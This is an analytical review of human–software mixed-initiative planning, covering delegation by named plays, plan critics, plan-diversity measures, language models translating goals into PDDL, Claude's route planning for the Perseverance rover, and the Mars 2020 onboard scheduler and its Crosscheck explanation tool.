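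The two papers' abstracts describe working software but mention no trials with users. The argument for sketching and advice therefore rests mostly on how well the design fits the difficulties experts have reported elsewhere.

### Calling a play

A coach can call a play by name because the players already know what it involves. Christopher Miller, in Ferguson and colleagues' collection, applies this to people who direct unmanned vehicles. He lists five things a person can give a subordinate, human or machine:

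- a goal to reach
- a plan to follow
- actions or situations to avoid
- actions or situations that the plan must include
- a policy, which states how much different outcomes are worth

Miller's group built a prototype for unmanned combat aircraft that accepted both plans and required elements. A mission leader who chose "airfield denial", one of its three main plays, then had to enter a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software already had the play's basic steps of flying in, attacking and flying out, so she could press "Finish Plan" and let it work out the details. As few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

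She could also open up the play and decide more of it herself, such as whether the aircraft flew in together or separately. The software could fill in whatever she left undecided, but it had to follow her choices or report that it could not, for example because the aircraft lacked the fuel to reach the target. How much detail she entered could depend on how much time she had and how far she trusted the planner.

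A separate system used policies to share out radio and data capacity on a battlefield. A commander could set the importance of requests for weather information at 0.2, but raise it to 0.8 for a particular reconnaissance task. The system could also settle disagreements between commanders. In Miller's example, a junior commander values a request at 0.9. Her superior values it at 0.5 and has chosen to overrule her. The commander above him values it at 0.7 and has chosen to average the two superiors' values, so the final figure is 0.6. The group used the same approach for airline dispatch, where crew scheduling, maintenance and marketing all have an interest in the decision.

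Miller says his group had not yet had the chance to test whether these designs improved performance. He also warns that delegating to a poorly trained or badly matched subordinate can create more work than it saves. The short commands are also risky because the mission leader's idea of airfield denial may differ from the software's definition, and she may not notice until she reads the details she meant to leave to the planner.

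### Software that only criticises

INSPECT checked air campaign plans but left all the planning to the expert. Valente, Blythe and colleagues write in *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems* that they designed it with air force planners at the Pentagon, who didn't want a tool that restricted them. The planners asked for suggestions instead of definitive answers, a reason for each criticism and, where possible, a fix.

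The expert entered the campaign's objectives in a plan editor, as sentences such as "Gain air superiority in the western region". Software could not reliably interpret free text, and the experts refused to write in a very different form. The developers noticed that the sentences followed a regular pattern, with fewer than 30 verbs and a few kinds of limit on time, area and resources. They turned this pattern into a grammar, and the editor offered valid ways to complete each sentence. While working out the grammar, the experts decided that some of their usual objectives were empty and dropped them, including "Conduct operations", which describes everything in an air campaign.

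INSPECT checked the plan for objectives that served no higher objective, sequences of events that contradicted each other, and missions for which no suitable aircraft was available. It listed the problems as warnings, cautions and notes, a convention pilots already knew, but never changed the plan.

Valente and colleagues say the errors INSPECT found in every expert's plan were unintentional and would otherwise have gone unnoticed. They don't report how many plans there were, how serious the errors were or how many of the criticisms were false alarms. Still, the result shows that an expert who understands every line of her own plan can miss mistakes in it.

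The developers also built PSMTool, which helped experts add their own checks to a system that criticises plans. An army officer might want to check that friendly forces were strong enough for each task in a battle. The officer would answer a few questions to classify the check, then specify how to calculate the strength required and the strength available. Four officers with a day's training each tried to add four checks to a system for army plans, two with the tool and two without. Using the tool, they completed more checks, worked faster and made fewer mistakes. A fifth officer, who had never programmed and had only a 45-minute introduction, added two checks in about the same time as the others.

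Five people is a very small sample, and the researchers call the results preliminary. But PSMTool addresses how an expert can correct the information the software uses, a problem that most of the other designs leave to a specialist.

A critic doesn't have to explain why it chose a plan, because it didn't choose one. For the same reason, it can't help an expert who has overlooked a better plan. If the geologist planned only the drive, a critic that looks for broken constraints would find none, even though the rover had energy left for another request.

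### Either side may change the plan

In the designs above, the person usually decides when the software should act. Strenzke (2019), in *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, argues that nobody can reliably decide beforehand which parts of a problem suit the person and which suit the software. His system therefore lets either of them start changing the plan or carrying out a task.

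The system supports a helicopter crew who also direct unmanned aircraft during a military mission. The crew plan tasks for these aircraft and can pass constraints to an automated planner, which can complete or revise the plan. The planner can also offer advice without being asked. Such advice suits a flight better than a morning planning meeting, because the situation may change while the crew are too busy to ask for help.

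Strenzke tested the planner in simulations of whole missions with eight German Army aviators, who flew with and without its support. They considered the simulated missions representative and found the planner's advice and solutions more useful than hindering. Strenzke acknowledges that eight people are too few for firm statistical conclusions, so his main evidence is their systematically collected opinions. Professional aviators are well placed to give these opinions because they know when an interruption in the cockpit is unwelcome, but their opinions can't establish that the missions went better with the planner.

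### Showing plans that differ in kind

An expert who helps build one plan may never see the alternatives. Smith suggested that planners should offer plans that differ in important ways, which requires some measure of importance. A computer can easily find differences between two long plans, but most of those differences won't matter to a commander.

Myers proposed a solution in Ferguson and colleagues' collection. A modeller labels the domain model with three kinds of information that mean something to the user: the types of activity in a plan, qualities such as speed or risk, and the roles that people, equipment and places fill. The software then compares plans by these labels. Myers tested the idea on nine plans for rescuing hostages from a town hall. One of them, here called B, fills 50 lines when printed as a list of tasks and subtasks. The table shows some of the differences the software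 found between B and another plan of similar size.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Activity missing from the other plan | Refuelling | Suppressing enemy air defences |
| Source of reconnaissance | Satellite | Ground team |
| Durability | Medium | Low |
| Fatigue of the forces | High | Medium |

An officer could discuss these differences without reading either plan in full. Myers also combined them into a single distance, so that software could pick out plans that are far apart:

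distance = *w*₁*T* + *w*₂*Q* + *w*₃*R*

*T* is the share of activity types that appear in only one of the plans. Plans A and B have eight types between them and differ on two, so *T* is 2/8, or 0.25. *Q* is the average difference in their qualities, here 0.14, and *R* measures how differently they fill their shared roles, here 0.53. The weights add up to 1, and with equal weights the distance between A and B is about 0.31.

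Variants of the same large plan were less than 0.2 apart, while the simplest and most elaborate plans were up to 0.58 apart. These distances are reassuring, because the person who wrote the plans had deliberately made some of them variants of others. But replacing a team with one that has the same skills counts as much as replacing it with one that has different skills, so Myers suggests refining the measure. She didn't test whether the summaries helped anyone choose a better plan.

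Design guidance has since adopted the general idea. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for the US research organisation MITRE, recommends that automation quickly generate several distinct courses of action and help people compare their consequences.

### Time and lost quality

Building a plan together takes more of an expert's time than requesting an automatic one. Miller's five selections are a minimum, and the mission leader must make more to control further details. Neither Miller nor Myers reports how long people took. A fair comparison would also count the time an expert spends studying and repairing an automatic plan, which could easily exceed the time spent building one together.

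Working in stages can also produce a worse plan. In the earlier example, the atmospheric images were valuable only alongside the spectrometer reading, and those two requests made the best pair, worth 7. A geologist who starts with the drive, the most valuable single request, can then reach a total of at most 6, by adding the reading. A planner that had the right values and considered all the requests together would have found the better pair.

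The loss may often be small, as it seems to have been when MAPGEN's users added requests in groups. The planner's advantage also depends on having the right values, which the team may not work out until they start planning.

Building a plan in stages doesn't always make it easier to understand, either. MAPGEN's users built their plans piece by piece and sometimes still couldn't see why something else wouldn't fit.

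### Holding on to the first idea

An expert may also become attached to an early idea and stop looking for others. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder observed this while designing Weasel, a program that helps military analysts predict what an enemy might do. Even experienced analysts overlooked possibilities, sometimes because they fixed on an assumption and forgot to question it when the situation changed. Software that faithfully completes an expert's sketch could make this worse, because it would turn a poor first idea into a finished plan with little effort from the expert.

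Weasel was meant to counter the problem by listing every arrangement of enemy forces that fitted the analyst's assumptions. She could change an assumption, see the new list and edit it. The researchers tested Weasel on 18 people who had spent between one and 21 years in the US armed forces. Their paper, in Ferguson and colleagues' collection, reports the results in unusual detail. Two evaluators scored the participants' answers to three scenarios from 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely.

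Answers were better with Weasel's help than without it, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (*p* = 0.018). The improvement came mainly from the 13 people with less than six years' experience. The five experts didn't improve significantly, though a real benefit could easily go undetected in a group that small.

In one scenario, the researchers used a case in which Weasel's list left out every arrangement where the enemy defended all the possible approaches. Only one person made this mistake when working by hand. More people made it with Weasel, although the paper gives the number as three in one place and five in another. Three of the five were experts.

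The researchers had hoped that people who worked on the problem first would resist a faulty suggestion, as an earlier study of flight planners had found. But four of the five had written their own answers before seeing Weasel's. Two of the experiment's three procedures began that way, so one would expect three or four out of five even if the order made no difference. There is no sign of a benefit here, though the numbers are too small to rule one out.

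The faulty scenario also shows a limit of giving people several plans. All four arrangements Weasel offered had the same gap because they came from the same rules. Alternatives can draw an expert's attention to choices she hadn't considered, but they won't reveal something the domain model leaves out of every plan.

### A worse plan that people use

Supporters of mixed-initiative planning can accept some loss of quality and reply that a slightly worse plan in use is better than an excellent one that nobody approves. Suppose an automatic plan is worth 100, a joint plan 95 and a plan made by hand 80. If experts approve the automatic plan with probability *p* and otherwise work by hand, the automatic planner gives an average value of

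100*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 + 20*p*

If experts always approve the joint plan, it is the better choice whenever *p* is below 0.75. If the joint plan is worth only 85, *p* must be below 0.25. The reply therefore holds only if experts reject automatic plans often enough and joint planning loses little enough value, and both figures will vary with the kind of work.

The evaluations of these systems don't include these figures. MAPGEN's developers observed which functions people used but didn't measure how much the users' choices worsened the plans. Strenzke compared using his system with having no support, but not with a planner working alone. Kirkpatrick and colleagues complained in 2005 that the field had no standard way to evaluate such systems and no clear measures of progress, and that most studies were designed to show that the approach could be useful.

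A rescue-robot experiment by Finzi and Orlandini, also in Ferguson and colleagues' collection, did compare control shared by a person and software with control by either one alone. Under shared control, the robot explored more areas than under software alone and had fewer collisions than under manual control, but it found about as many victims as under software alone. This supports the claim that a person and software can do better together, but not the claim about acceptance, because nobody had to approve a plan.

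Weasel's experiment came closest to testing the reply. People had to choose between their own answers and Weasel's complete set under one procedure, but could use parts of Weasel's set to revise their own under another. The paper reports only the overall scores with and without Weasel. Comparing the two procedures would have shown how often people rejected Weasel's whole set, and whether they did better when they could combine it with their own answers.

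## Can experts state goals and ask questions in ordinary language?

The air campaign planners who used INSPECT had to fit their objectives to a grammar. Large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to interpret and write it, may make such grammars unnecessary. An expert could type a request in her own words and have a model translate it into input for a conventional planner. She could also have the model write the plan itself, as a NASA team did for two Mars rover drives in December 2025.

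### Translating for a conventional planner

Fouilhé and colleagues built a system in which language models translate and conventional software does the planning. They gave the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, four separate jobs:

- The goal translator turns a wish into a formula for the planner, or reports that it cannot express the wish.
- The question translator identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns.
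- The question suggester offers one to three questions that might help at that point.
- The explanation translator puts the calculated answer into ordinary language.

Their example is a parent planning a family afternoon, who types "never bring kids shopping". The goal translator has a list of the objects in the problem and the kinds of facts that the domain model can represent. From these it builds the formula

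□ ¬at(kid, store)

The square means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the kid must never be at the store during the plan. The formula is written in linear temporal logic, the language the drone researchers translated their participants' instructions into by hand. The parent can make the rule required, or leave it optional and ask what she would have to give up to follow it.

For example, suppose the parent has three goals: shopping, cooking dinner and taking the kids to a match. Dinner and the match both take up the evening, so the conflict set is the pair {cooking, match}. The paper prints it as two sets, {cooking} and {match}, but by its own definition that would mean each goal was impossible even on its own. The correction sets are {cooking} and {match}, because dropping either goal resolves the conflict.

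The current plan includes the match, and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?"

1. The question translator classifies this as a "how" question about cooking.
2. The conventional software looks for correction sets that don't include cooking, and finds {match}.
3. The explanation translator replies that she would need to cancel the match.

The language models don't determine whether the parent can fit in both dinner and the match, but they can still affect the answer because the system treats "can" and "how" questions differently. If the parent asks "Can I cook dinner?", the standard answer is no, because she would have to give up the match.

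That kind of answer could mislead a geologist. If her rover plan includes the spectrometer reading and the atmospheric images, and she asks "Can the rover do the drive?", a simple "no" could convince her that no plan can include the drive. The explanation translator receives the correction sets as well as the conflict sets, so it could add that dropping either the reading or the images would make room for the drive. Whether it does depends on how the language model words the reply.

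### A test with 131 people

In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions. They asked only a narrow range of questions and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended, so the system has a question suggester.

Fouilhé and colleagues then recruited 131 people online for the main study and paid them £4.20 each, plus a bonus of up to £5 for a good score. One group of 65 chose questions from a fixed list and received standard replies built from templates. The other 66 used the language models and could type a question or click a suggested one. Both groups' answers came from the same conflict sets and correction sets, so the study compared two ways of presenting the same explanations.

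After a video and a practice problem with eight goals, participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's day from 19 possible activities, such as homework, sports training and housework. Only the parent could drive. Each activity was worth one to three points, and the best possible total was 27. To reach it, participants had to give up six activities, including a drink with friends worth three points. They chose which goals to require and learned whether a plan could achieve them, but they never saw the plans.

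| | Templates | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average best score | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached 27 points | 9 | 10 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant. The language-model group seemed to reach good scores in fewer attempts, but individual results varied too much to be sure, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared scores by time instead. The group still rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, both for improving their plans and for making the task easier.

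The language-model group asked half as many questions, but one question could trigger several checks. Participants often clicked on a suggestion to ask whether any other goals would fit, and the software then checked every missing goal separately. On average, a participant's 11.4 questions led to about 42 such checks.

In this group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. The template group showed no such pattern. The researchers suggest that people who engaged more with the conversation got more out of it. Keen participants may instead have asked more questions and also tried harder at everything else, but then the template group should probably have shown the same pattern.

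Suggested questions made up 61.7% of those the language-model group asked, and half of the conversations ended after one question and one reply. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having good questions to click on, which a well-designed menu could also provide. Domain experts might type more of their own questions. Fouilhé and colleagues expect them to ask more complex questions than lay users, but have not yet tested this.

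In 91 of 100 randomly chosen questions that the researchers checked, the question translator had identified both the type and the goals correctly. In most of the errors, it either asked for unnecessary clarification, which only delayed the answer, or treated a new question as a follow-up and sent it straight to the explanation translator, which then had to reply without a new calculation. Users typically responded to these failures by asking for clarification. The study didn't measure how accurately the explanation translator summarised the results, and with so many conflict sets to choose from, a summary could easily leave out the one that mattered.

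The researchers switched off the goal translator so that everyone would work on the same problem. The results therefore give no evidence that people can state their goals successfully in ordinary language.

### Describing a mission to an underwater vehicle

Stating goals is central to the tool that Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues (2025) describe in *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots*. The tool is for people who plan and supervise missions for autonomous underwater vehicles. An operator first specifies the mission with help from what the developers call a task-bot. After the planner produces a plan, the tool explains it and helps her explore alternatives.

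Combining these steps makes sense because an operator who discovers a missing instruction while asking about a plan can add it in the same conversation, without first finding a modeller. Lindsay and colleagues describe the tool as ongoing work and demonstrate it with an example walkthrough, so it is too early to say how well operators would do with it.

Earlier systems for underwater vehicles did parts of the same job. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) describes a chat program called MIRIAM, which let operators ask about a mission's progress and the vehicles' state. Word2Wave, by Chen, Blow and colleagues (2024), turns speech or text into mission commands and shows the mission on a map.

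Some of an operator's concepts may be missing from the domain model, as fog was in the drone study. For example, she might want the vehicle to survey the northern half of a site before the southern half when the model contains only numbered points. *Bridging the Human-Agent Representation Gap for Decision-Making Explanations in Autonomous Robots* (Munafo, 2025) describes a way to add certain concepts of space and time to a model automatically, though a modeller would still have to add other kinds. A qualitative user study with underwater scenarios indicated that people could use the new concepts to ask questions and shape a mission's objectives, and that the software could use them to give more relevant answers.

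### How often is the translation right?

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested goal translation for a company that uses planners to test video games. A tester describes a situation that the game should be able to reach, and the planner searches for a way to reach it. The company's employees wrote 90 goals for eight domains, including rovers, car parking and several imitations of video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had no experience of PDDL and had not seen the domain models.

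PDDL could express 45 of the 90 goals with the given domain model. The researchers gave each of six language models the domain model, a list of objects and one goal at a time. The language model had to return a formal goal or explain why it couldn't.

The six models got between 92% and 96% right, and only one of the 540 responses contained invalid syntax. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made four mistakes. In one, it refused to translate a goal that PDDL could express, which a user would notice immediately. In two others, it returned a formula for a goal that the domain model could not express. The fourth was presumably a valid formula with the wrong meaning. These last three mistakes would have reached the planner without any warning to the user.

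With an early prompt, the language models often produced formulas for goals that PDDL could not express. Balyo and colleagues reduced this by adding to the prompt a list of reasons why a translation might be impossible, such as a missing object or an ambiguous request. They checked only that a model refused to translate these goals, so its stated reason could still have been wrong.

They also found that accuracy fell on large problems when they included the full starting state, so they left it out. That is a sensible compromise for their tests, but a rover team might well ask for the arm to finish where it started, and a translator can't write that goal without being given the starting position.

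Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. They conclude that stating requirements formally is the main bottleneck in making LLM agents safe. They give seven of their nine main claims the lowest of four certainty ratings, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow fields.

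The tests differ too much to compare the two sets of figures directly. Balyo and colleagues supplied a finished domain model and asked for one goal at a time, which probably made the task easier. Newer language models than the ones they tested may do better still. But a mission team has many requests. If a translator has a 95% chance of getting each request right, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 36% chance of getting 20 requests all right.

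### When a wrong translation looks right

Suppose the parent has two children, Alice and Bob. "Never bring kids shopping" then has to cover both:

□ (¬at(Alice, store) ∧ ¬at(Bob, store))

The symbol ∧ means "and". If the translator leaves out the second half, the formula is still valid, and the planner may return a plan in which Bob goes shopping. The parent might not notice, because the translator also writes the short label she sees on her screen. The label could still read "kids never go shopping", with the goal marked as achieved. If she asked about it, the explanation would use the same label.

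A rule that is too strict is easier to spot than one that is too weak. If the formula kept both children out of the whole city centre, some of their activities would disappear from the plan and the parent would probably ask why. A rule that is too weak removes no activities, and the extra freedom may even let the planner find a plan with a better score.

A very small change to a formal goal can alter what it requires. The sample answer that Balyo and colleagues gave to the language models requires a player to have built a certain tank and to have at least 1,000 units of resources. If the two sides of the comparison were swapped, the goal would require *at most* 1,000 units. Both versions are valid PDDL, and the planner could satisfy the wrong one by wasting resources.

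Software can prove that a plan satisfies a formula, but the proof is misleading if the formula doesn't match what the expert asked for. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

### Checking the translation

One check is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and ask the user to confirm it. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, a user types "deliver p2 before p0", and the system restates this as "p0 is not delivered to lopez until p2 is delivered to jones". The user can see that the system added two destinations, but she may not notice that the restated rule would also allow a plan that never delivers p0.

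The restatement is useful only if it is derived from the formula. The instructions for this goal translator ask for the formula, the label and the restatement in a single response, so a language model could write a faulty formula but still paraphrase the user's sentence correctly. It would be safer to give the formula alone to a second translator, or to produce the restatement from it with fixed rules. Fouilhé and colleagues mention another approach from earlier work, which is to translate a sentence piece by piece so that ambiguities come up one at a time.

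Running the planner is another check. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests generated PDDL this way, using problems with different numbers of objects. If the planner can't read the input or finds no plan, the translation may be wrong. But the planner would accept the rule that covers only Alice.

The user can also look at an example plan, but a single example may mislead her. The planner might return a plan in which neither child goes to the store, and the parent would approve it without discovering that the rule left out Bob. She would learn more from a plan chosen to distinguish two possible meanings of the rule, such as one in which Bob goes shopping while Alice stays at home. The software can choose such a plan only if it has identified both meanings.

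A simulation works through a plan in more detail and can reveal effects the planner left out, such as a drive that uses more energy than the domain model allows. It is useful only if it has better information than the planner had. It could show Bob arriving at the store, but someone who knows the parent's wishes would still have to recognise that as a mistake.

### When the language model writes the plan

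If the language model writes the plan itself, nobody has to translate the goal into a formula. Early studies found language models poor at planning, but *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes substantial progress since then, citing a 2025 evaluation by Corrêa and colleagues in which GPT-5 performed as well as LAMA, an established conventional planner, on problems from international planning competitions. The strongest language models also solved block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks, some with plans of more than a thousand steps. They kept much of this ability when the researchers disguised the names in the problems, so they were not relying only on familiar words.

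Fouilhé and colleagues cite the same evaluation, but as part of their argument that language models are not yet reliable enough to handle complex planning alone. Both readings are defensible, because a language model can match a conventional planner's results across a benchmark and still return a faulty plan in a particular case. A conventional planner applies the domain model's conditions at every step, so barring software errors, any plan it returns is valid in that model. A separate program can check a language model's plan against the same conditions, but only if somebody has written the domain model.

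The drives on Mars used a different kind of plan, a route marked with waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Human drivers normally plan this route by studying images of the ground. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how a team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave this job to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which can also interpret images. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

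According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers first had to collect data and experience from years of driving the rover and give them to Claude. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a route, revised the waypoints over several rounds and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.

Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The simulation confirmed that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software and predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the way.

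The engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one point it passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than those from orbit, but Claude had planned without the ground pictures, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. JPL's announcement gives a slightly different impression, describing a route made from the same images and data that human route planners use, but without their input. Anthropic's version is probably more accurate on this point, since the company had little reason to invent corrections to its own product's work.

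A route is unusually easy for experts to check. The drivers could compare it with pictures of the ground and see that it ran close to the sand, without knowing why Claude had chosen each waypoint. They could also correct it directly, whereas a MAPGEN user who disliked part of a plan might have to adjust several constraints and run the planner again. Unlike a plan for the rover's whole day, a route also involves no choice about which scientist's request to leave out.

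The two successful drives are weak evidence that the routes were good. Perseverance can steer around obstacles between waypoints by itself, so its safe arrival was not due to the planned route alone. NASA published an image comparing Claude's planned route for the second drive with the one the rover took, but neither JPL nor Anthropic compares Claude's routes with those human drivers would have chosen for the same ground.

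Anthropic also reports that the engineers estimate this method will halve the time it takes to plan a route. This is a forecast, and the company has a commercial interest in it. A proper measurement would have to include the time the engineers spend on checks and corrections.

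## How did the Perseverance rover's operators come to accept a planner?

By the time Claude planned those two drives, a conventional planner had been scheduling Perseverance's daily activities for more than two years. It runs on the rover, and its developers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) call it the Onboard Planner. It entered primary operations on 5 October 2023 (Parjan and Gaines, 2024, *In OBP We Trust*).

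The planner is mostly a scheduler, despite its name, because people still decide what the rover should do. It also determines when the rover sleeps, when its equipment warms up, and whether there is room for activities people have marked as optional. An earlier generation of rover staff had avoided MAPGEN's most automatic function, but the Perseverance team let a program change the day's schedule on Mars without human approval.

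### The cost of waiting

*Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem JPL wanted to solve. Staff used to give each activity a fixed start time and a cautious estimate of its length, so if a drive ended early, the rover waited for the next start time.

Perseverance's power source produces energy all the time, but the rover uses more than that whenever it is awake. Waiting awake therefore drains the battery, which recharges only during sleep. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) cites data showing that the Curiosity rover's activities took 28% less time than predicted on average. At that rate, an activity planned for 100 minutes would finish 28 minutes early, leaving the rover awake with nothing to do.

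A scheduler on the rover can start the next activity early or put the rover to sleep. It can also use the actual temperature and an up-to-date estimate of the battery's charge, whereas staff on Earth have to predict both hours ahead.

After the rover landed in February 2021, the team began with a more modest tool, a scheduler on Earth called Copilot. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that by March 2021 Copilot was scheduling the rover's sleep and heating automatically. Staff still set exact times for their own activities, so Copilot only had to check those times and add whatever the activities required. This job was probably easy to hand over, because few scientists are likely to have strong views on when to warm up a motor.

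### A scheduler that never goes back

Copilot and the Onboard Planner share a core algorithm. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, calls it greedy, which means that it finds a good place for one activity and moves on. It takes the activities in order of priority and does the following for each:

1. It finds the start times that the activity's constraints allow, given everything already in the schedule.
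2. Among these, it looks for a time when the rover will have enough power and can fit in any heating and waking that the activity needs.
3. If there is no such time, it leaves the activity out.
4. It goes on to the next activity and never moves or removes an earlier one.

This can miss a workable schedule. Suppose a measurement and a rock brushing both need the rover's arm for an hour. The measurement has the higher priority and can start at any time from 10:00 to 13:00, while the brushing must start between 10:00 and 10:30. The scheduler puts the measurement at 10:00 and then can't fit in the brushing. Moving the measurement to 11:00 would make room for both, but the scheduler doesn't move activities once it has placed them.

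Swapping the priorities would also solve the problem. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the software sets priorities by rules of thumb, then uses a "squeaky wheel" method to move up activities that have caused trouble. This makes failures less common but doesn't rule them out.

The designers accepted this weakness because the rover's computer is so slow. According to Agrawal and colleagues, an ordinary 2016 processor is over 1,000 times faster, and the scheduler gets only part of the rover computer's time. Each run was allowed 60 seconds. Gaines reports that runs averaged six seconds in the first year of flight.

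Copilot runs on much faster computers than the rover's and could search more thoroughly, but the team gave it the same limits as the onboard planner so that staff on Earth could see roughly what the rover would do. They gave up some quality in the ground schedule to make the rover more predictable.

### How Crosscheck explains a failure

Staff need to know why Copilot leaves out an activity, so Agrawal and colleagues built a tool called Crosscheck to explain it. Crosscheck first looks for the earliest point in the scheduling order at which the activity would have failed.

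Suppose an image is seventeenth in the order and doesn't fit. Crosscheck could rerun the scheduler again and again, adding the sixteen earlier activities one at a time and trying the image after each. It uses a binary search instead, which halves the range with every run:

- After the first eight activities, the image still fits.
- After the first twelve, it doesn't.
- After the first ten, it fits.
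- After the first eleven, it doesn't.

Four runs are enough to show that the image first fails once the eleventh activity is in the schedule, so an operator knows that changing activities twelve to sixteen won't help. If she fixes the first conflict, one of those later activities may cause another, which Crosscheck will show her next time.

A binary search works only if an image that fails after eleven activities would also fail after twelve or thirteen. That might not be true if the image needed the drill stowed and only the thirteenth activity stowed it. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until every earlier activity that could meet it is in the schedule.

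The next step is to find out which constraints are responsible. For each kind of constraint, Crosscheck calculates the times it would allow, which the developers call valid intervals. In this example, the image could start at the following times:

| Constraint | Start times it allows |
|---|---|
| The scientist's time window | 10:00 to 12:00 |
| The image comes after the drive | 11:30 onwards |
| The camera mast is free | Up to 11:00, or from 13:00 |

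Crosscheck tests each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops when it finds a group that leaves no time. Here, each constraint leaves some time by itself. The time window and the drive leave 11:30 to 12:00, the time window and the mast leave 10:00 to 11:00, and the drive and the mast leave any time from 13:00. All three together leave no time, so Crosscheck reports all three. The operator could fix this by extending the time window to 13:00.

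This conflict set is small compared with MAPGEN's, which could contain hundreds of members. Seven kinds of constraint form only 127 possible groups to check, and in realistic plans the smallest incompatible group never had more than three members.

Part of the difference comes from counting, because Crosscheck combines all constraints of the same kind before it starts. But the greedy method also makes explanations simpler. Once the scheduler has placed the drive, Crosscheck can treat its time, 11:30, as fixed. In MAPGEN the drive could still move, so an explanation had to include everything that prevented it from moving far enough. The shape of the constraints also keeps explanations simple. If each one allowed a single unbroken range of times, one or two constraints would be enough to explain any conflict. Larger groups are needed only when a constraint has a gap in its allowed times, as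 the mast's does.

Crosscheck's simpler explanation also covers less. It shows why the image doesn't fit around the first eleven activities at their present times, but not whether it would fit if they moved. For the rock brushing, it would correctly report that the arm was busy throughout the brushing's time window. The operator would have to work out that she could delay the measurement until 11:00. Crosscheck does at least let her view the schedule at each step, so she could see what was using the arm.

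Agrawal and colleagues contrast their tool with MAPGEN, which they say did not explicitly show why the planner could not achieve the desired result. MAPGEN's developers reported that it did show why, but in a form that only the developers used while building plans, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

### Energy and unfamiliar words

Sometimes the constraints leave a suitable time for an activity, but the rover doesn't have enough energy. The shortage may have no single cause, because many activities have drained the battery over several hours. Crosscheck lets the operator choose a time and lists everything that has used energy up to then, with the largest amounts first. In one of the paper's examples, warming up the drive system comes first and warming up the arm second, far ahead of everything else. An operator might then move one of these activities to later in the day.

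The list can mislead her if the battery was full at some point that morning. Anything that used energy before then has no effect on the later shortage, but it still appears on the list. The developers planned to remove such entries. They also planned to have Crosscheck suggest specific changes, which would help because operators can't change every constraint. A scientist may be able to widen a time window but can't make an instrument work during a radio pass if the two interfere.

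During development, the science planners who would use Crosscheck tested it in weekly sessions. Agrawal and colleagues report that the feedback was positive and that users could usually tell what to change just from the short notes attached to each failed activity. But people without a scheduling background did not know terms such as "valid intervals". To understand everything on the screen, they also had to know how Copilot worked, particularly that it scheduled activities in priority order. The developers concluded that new users would need in-depth training.

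This is a summary of impressions from before the landing, and it gives no count of users or failures. It still compares well with most tests of planning explanations, because the users were mission staff working with the software they were about to use.

### Saying what you want in advance

*COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, describes the web-based program in which the mission's staff enter their plans. At first, staff set an exact time for each block of activities. Later they could give a range of times and conditions instead. For example, they might require that imaging of a new location start only after the drive has succeeded, and finish before a particular radio pass and at least an hour before sunset.

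If a scientist schedules an image for 13:00, nobody can tell whether 13:20 would work as well. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that users already know what they want and "the trick is to get them to be upfront about it".

That seems to contradict the interviews with Mars staff, in which scientists worked out their intentions gradually by talking to each other. The two accounts probably describe different stages. By the time someone enters a time window, the team has usually decided whether to make the observation. Often they still need only a fact about the light or the instrument, which a specialist knows but never had to write down when everything had a fixed time.

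COCPIT accepted ranges and conditions under the old method too, so staff could practise entering them before the rover depended on them. This also gave the developers several chances to improve the screens.

One early design choice turned out to be too strict. When staff grouped activities into a block, the software had to merge their time windows into one. The developers were afraid of breaking promises to the science teams, so they allowed only times that suited every activity. If one image could run from 10:00 to 12:00 and another from 11:30 to 14:00, the block would get just the half hour they had in common. Hazelrig and colleagues say that this felt "draconian". The developers learned only by asking that the teams would accept a looser method that was easier to use and should still work 99% of the time.

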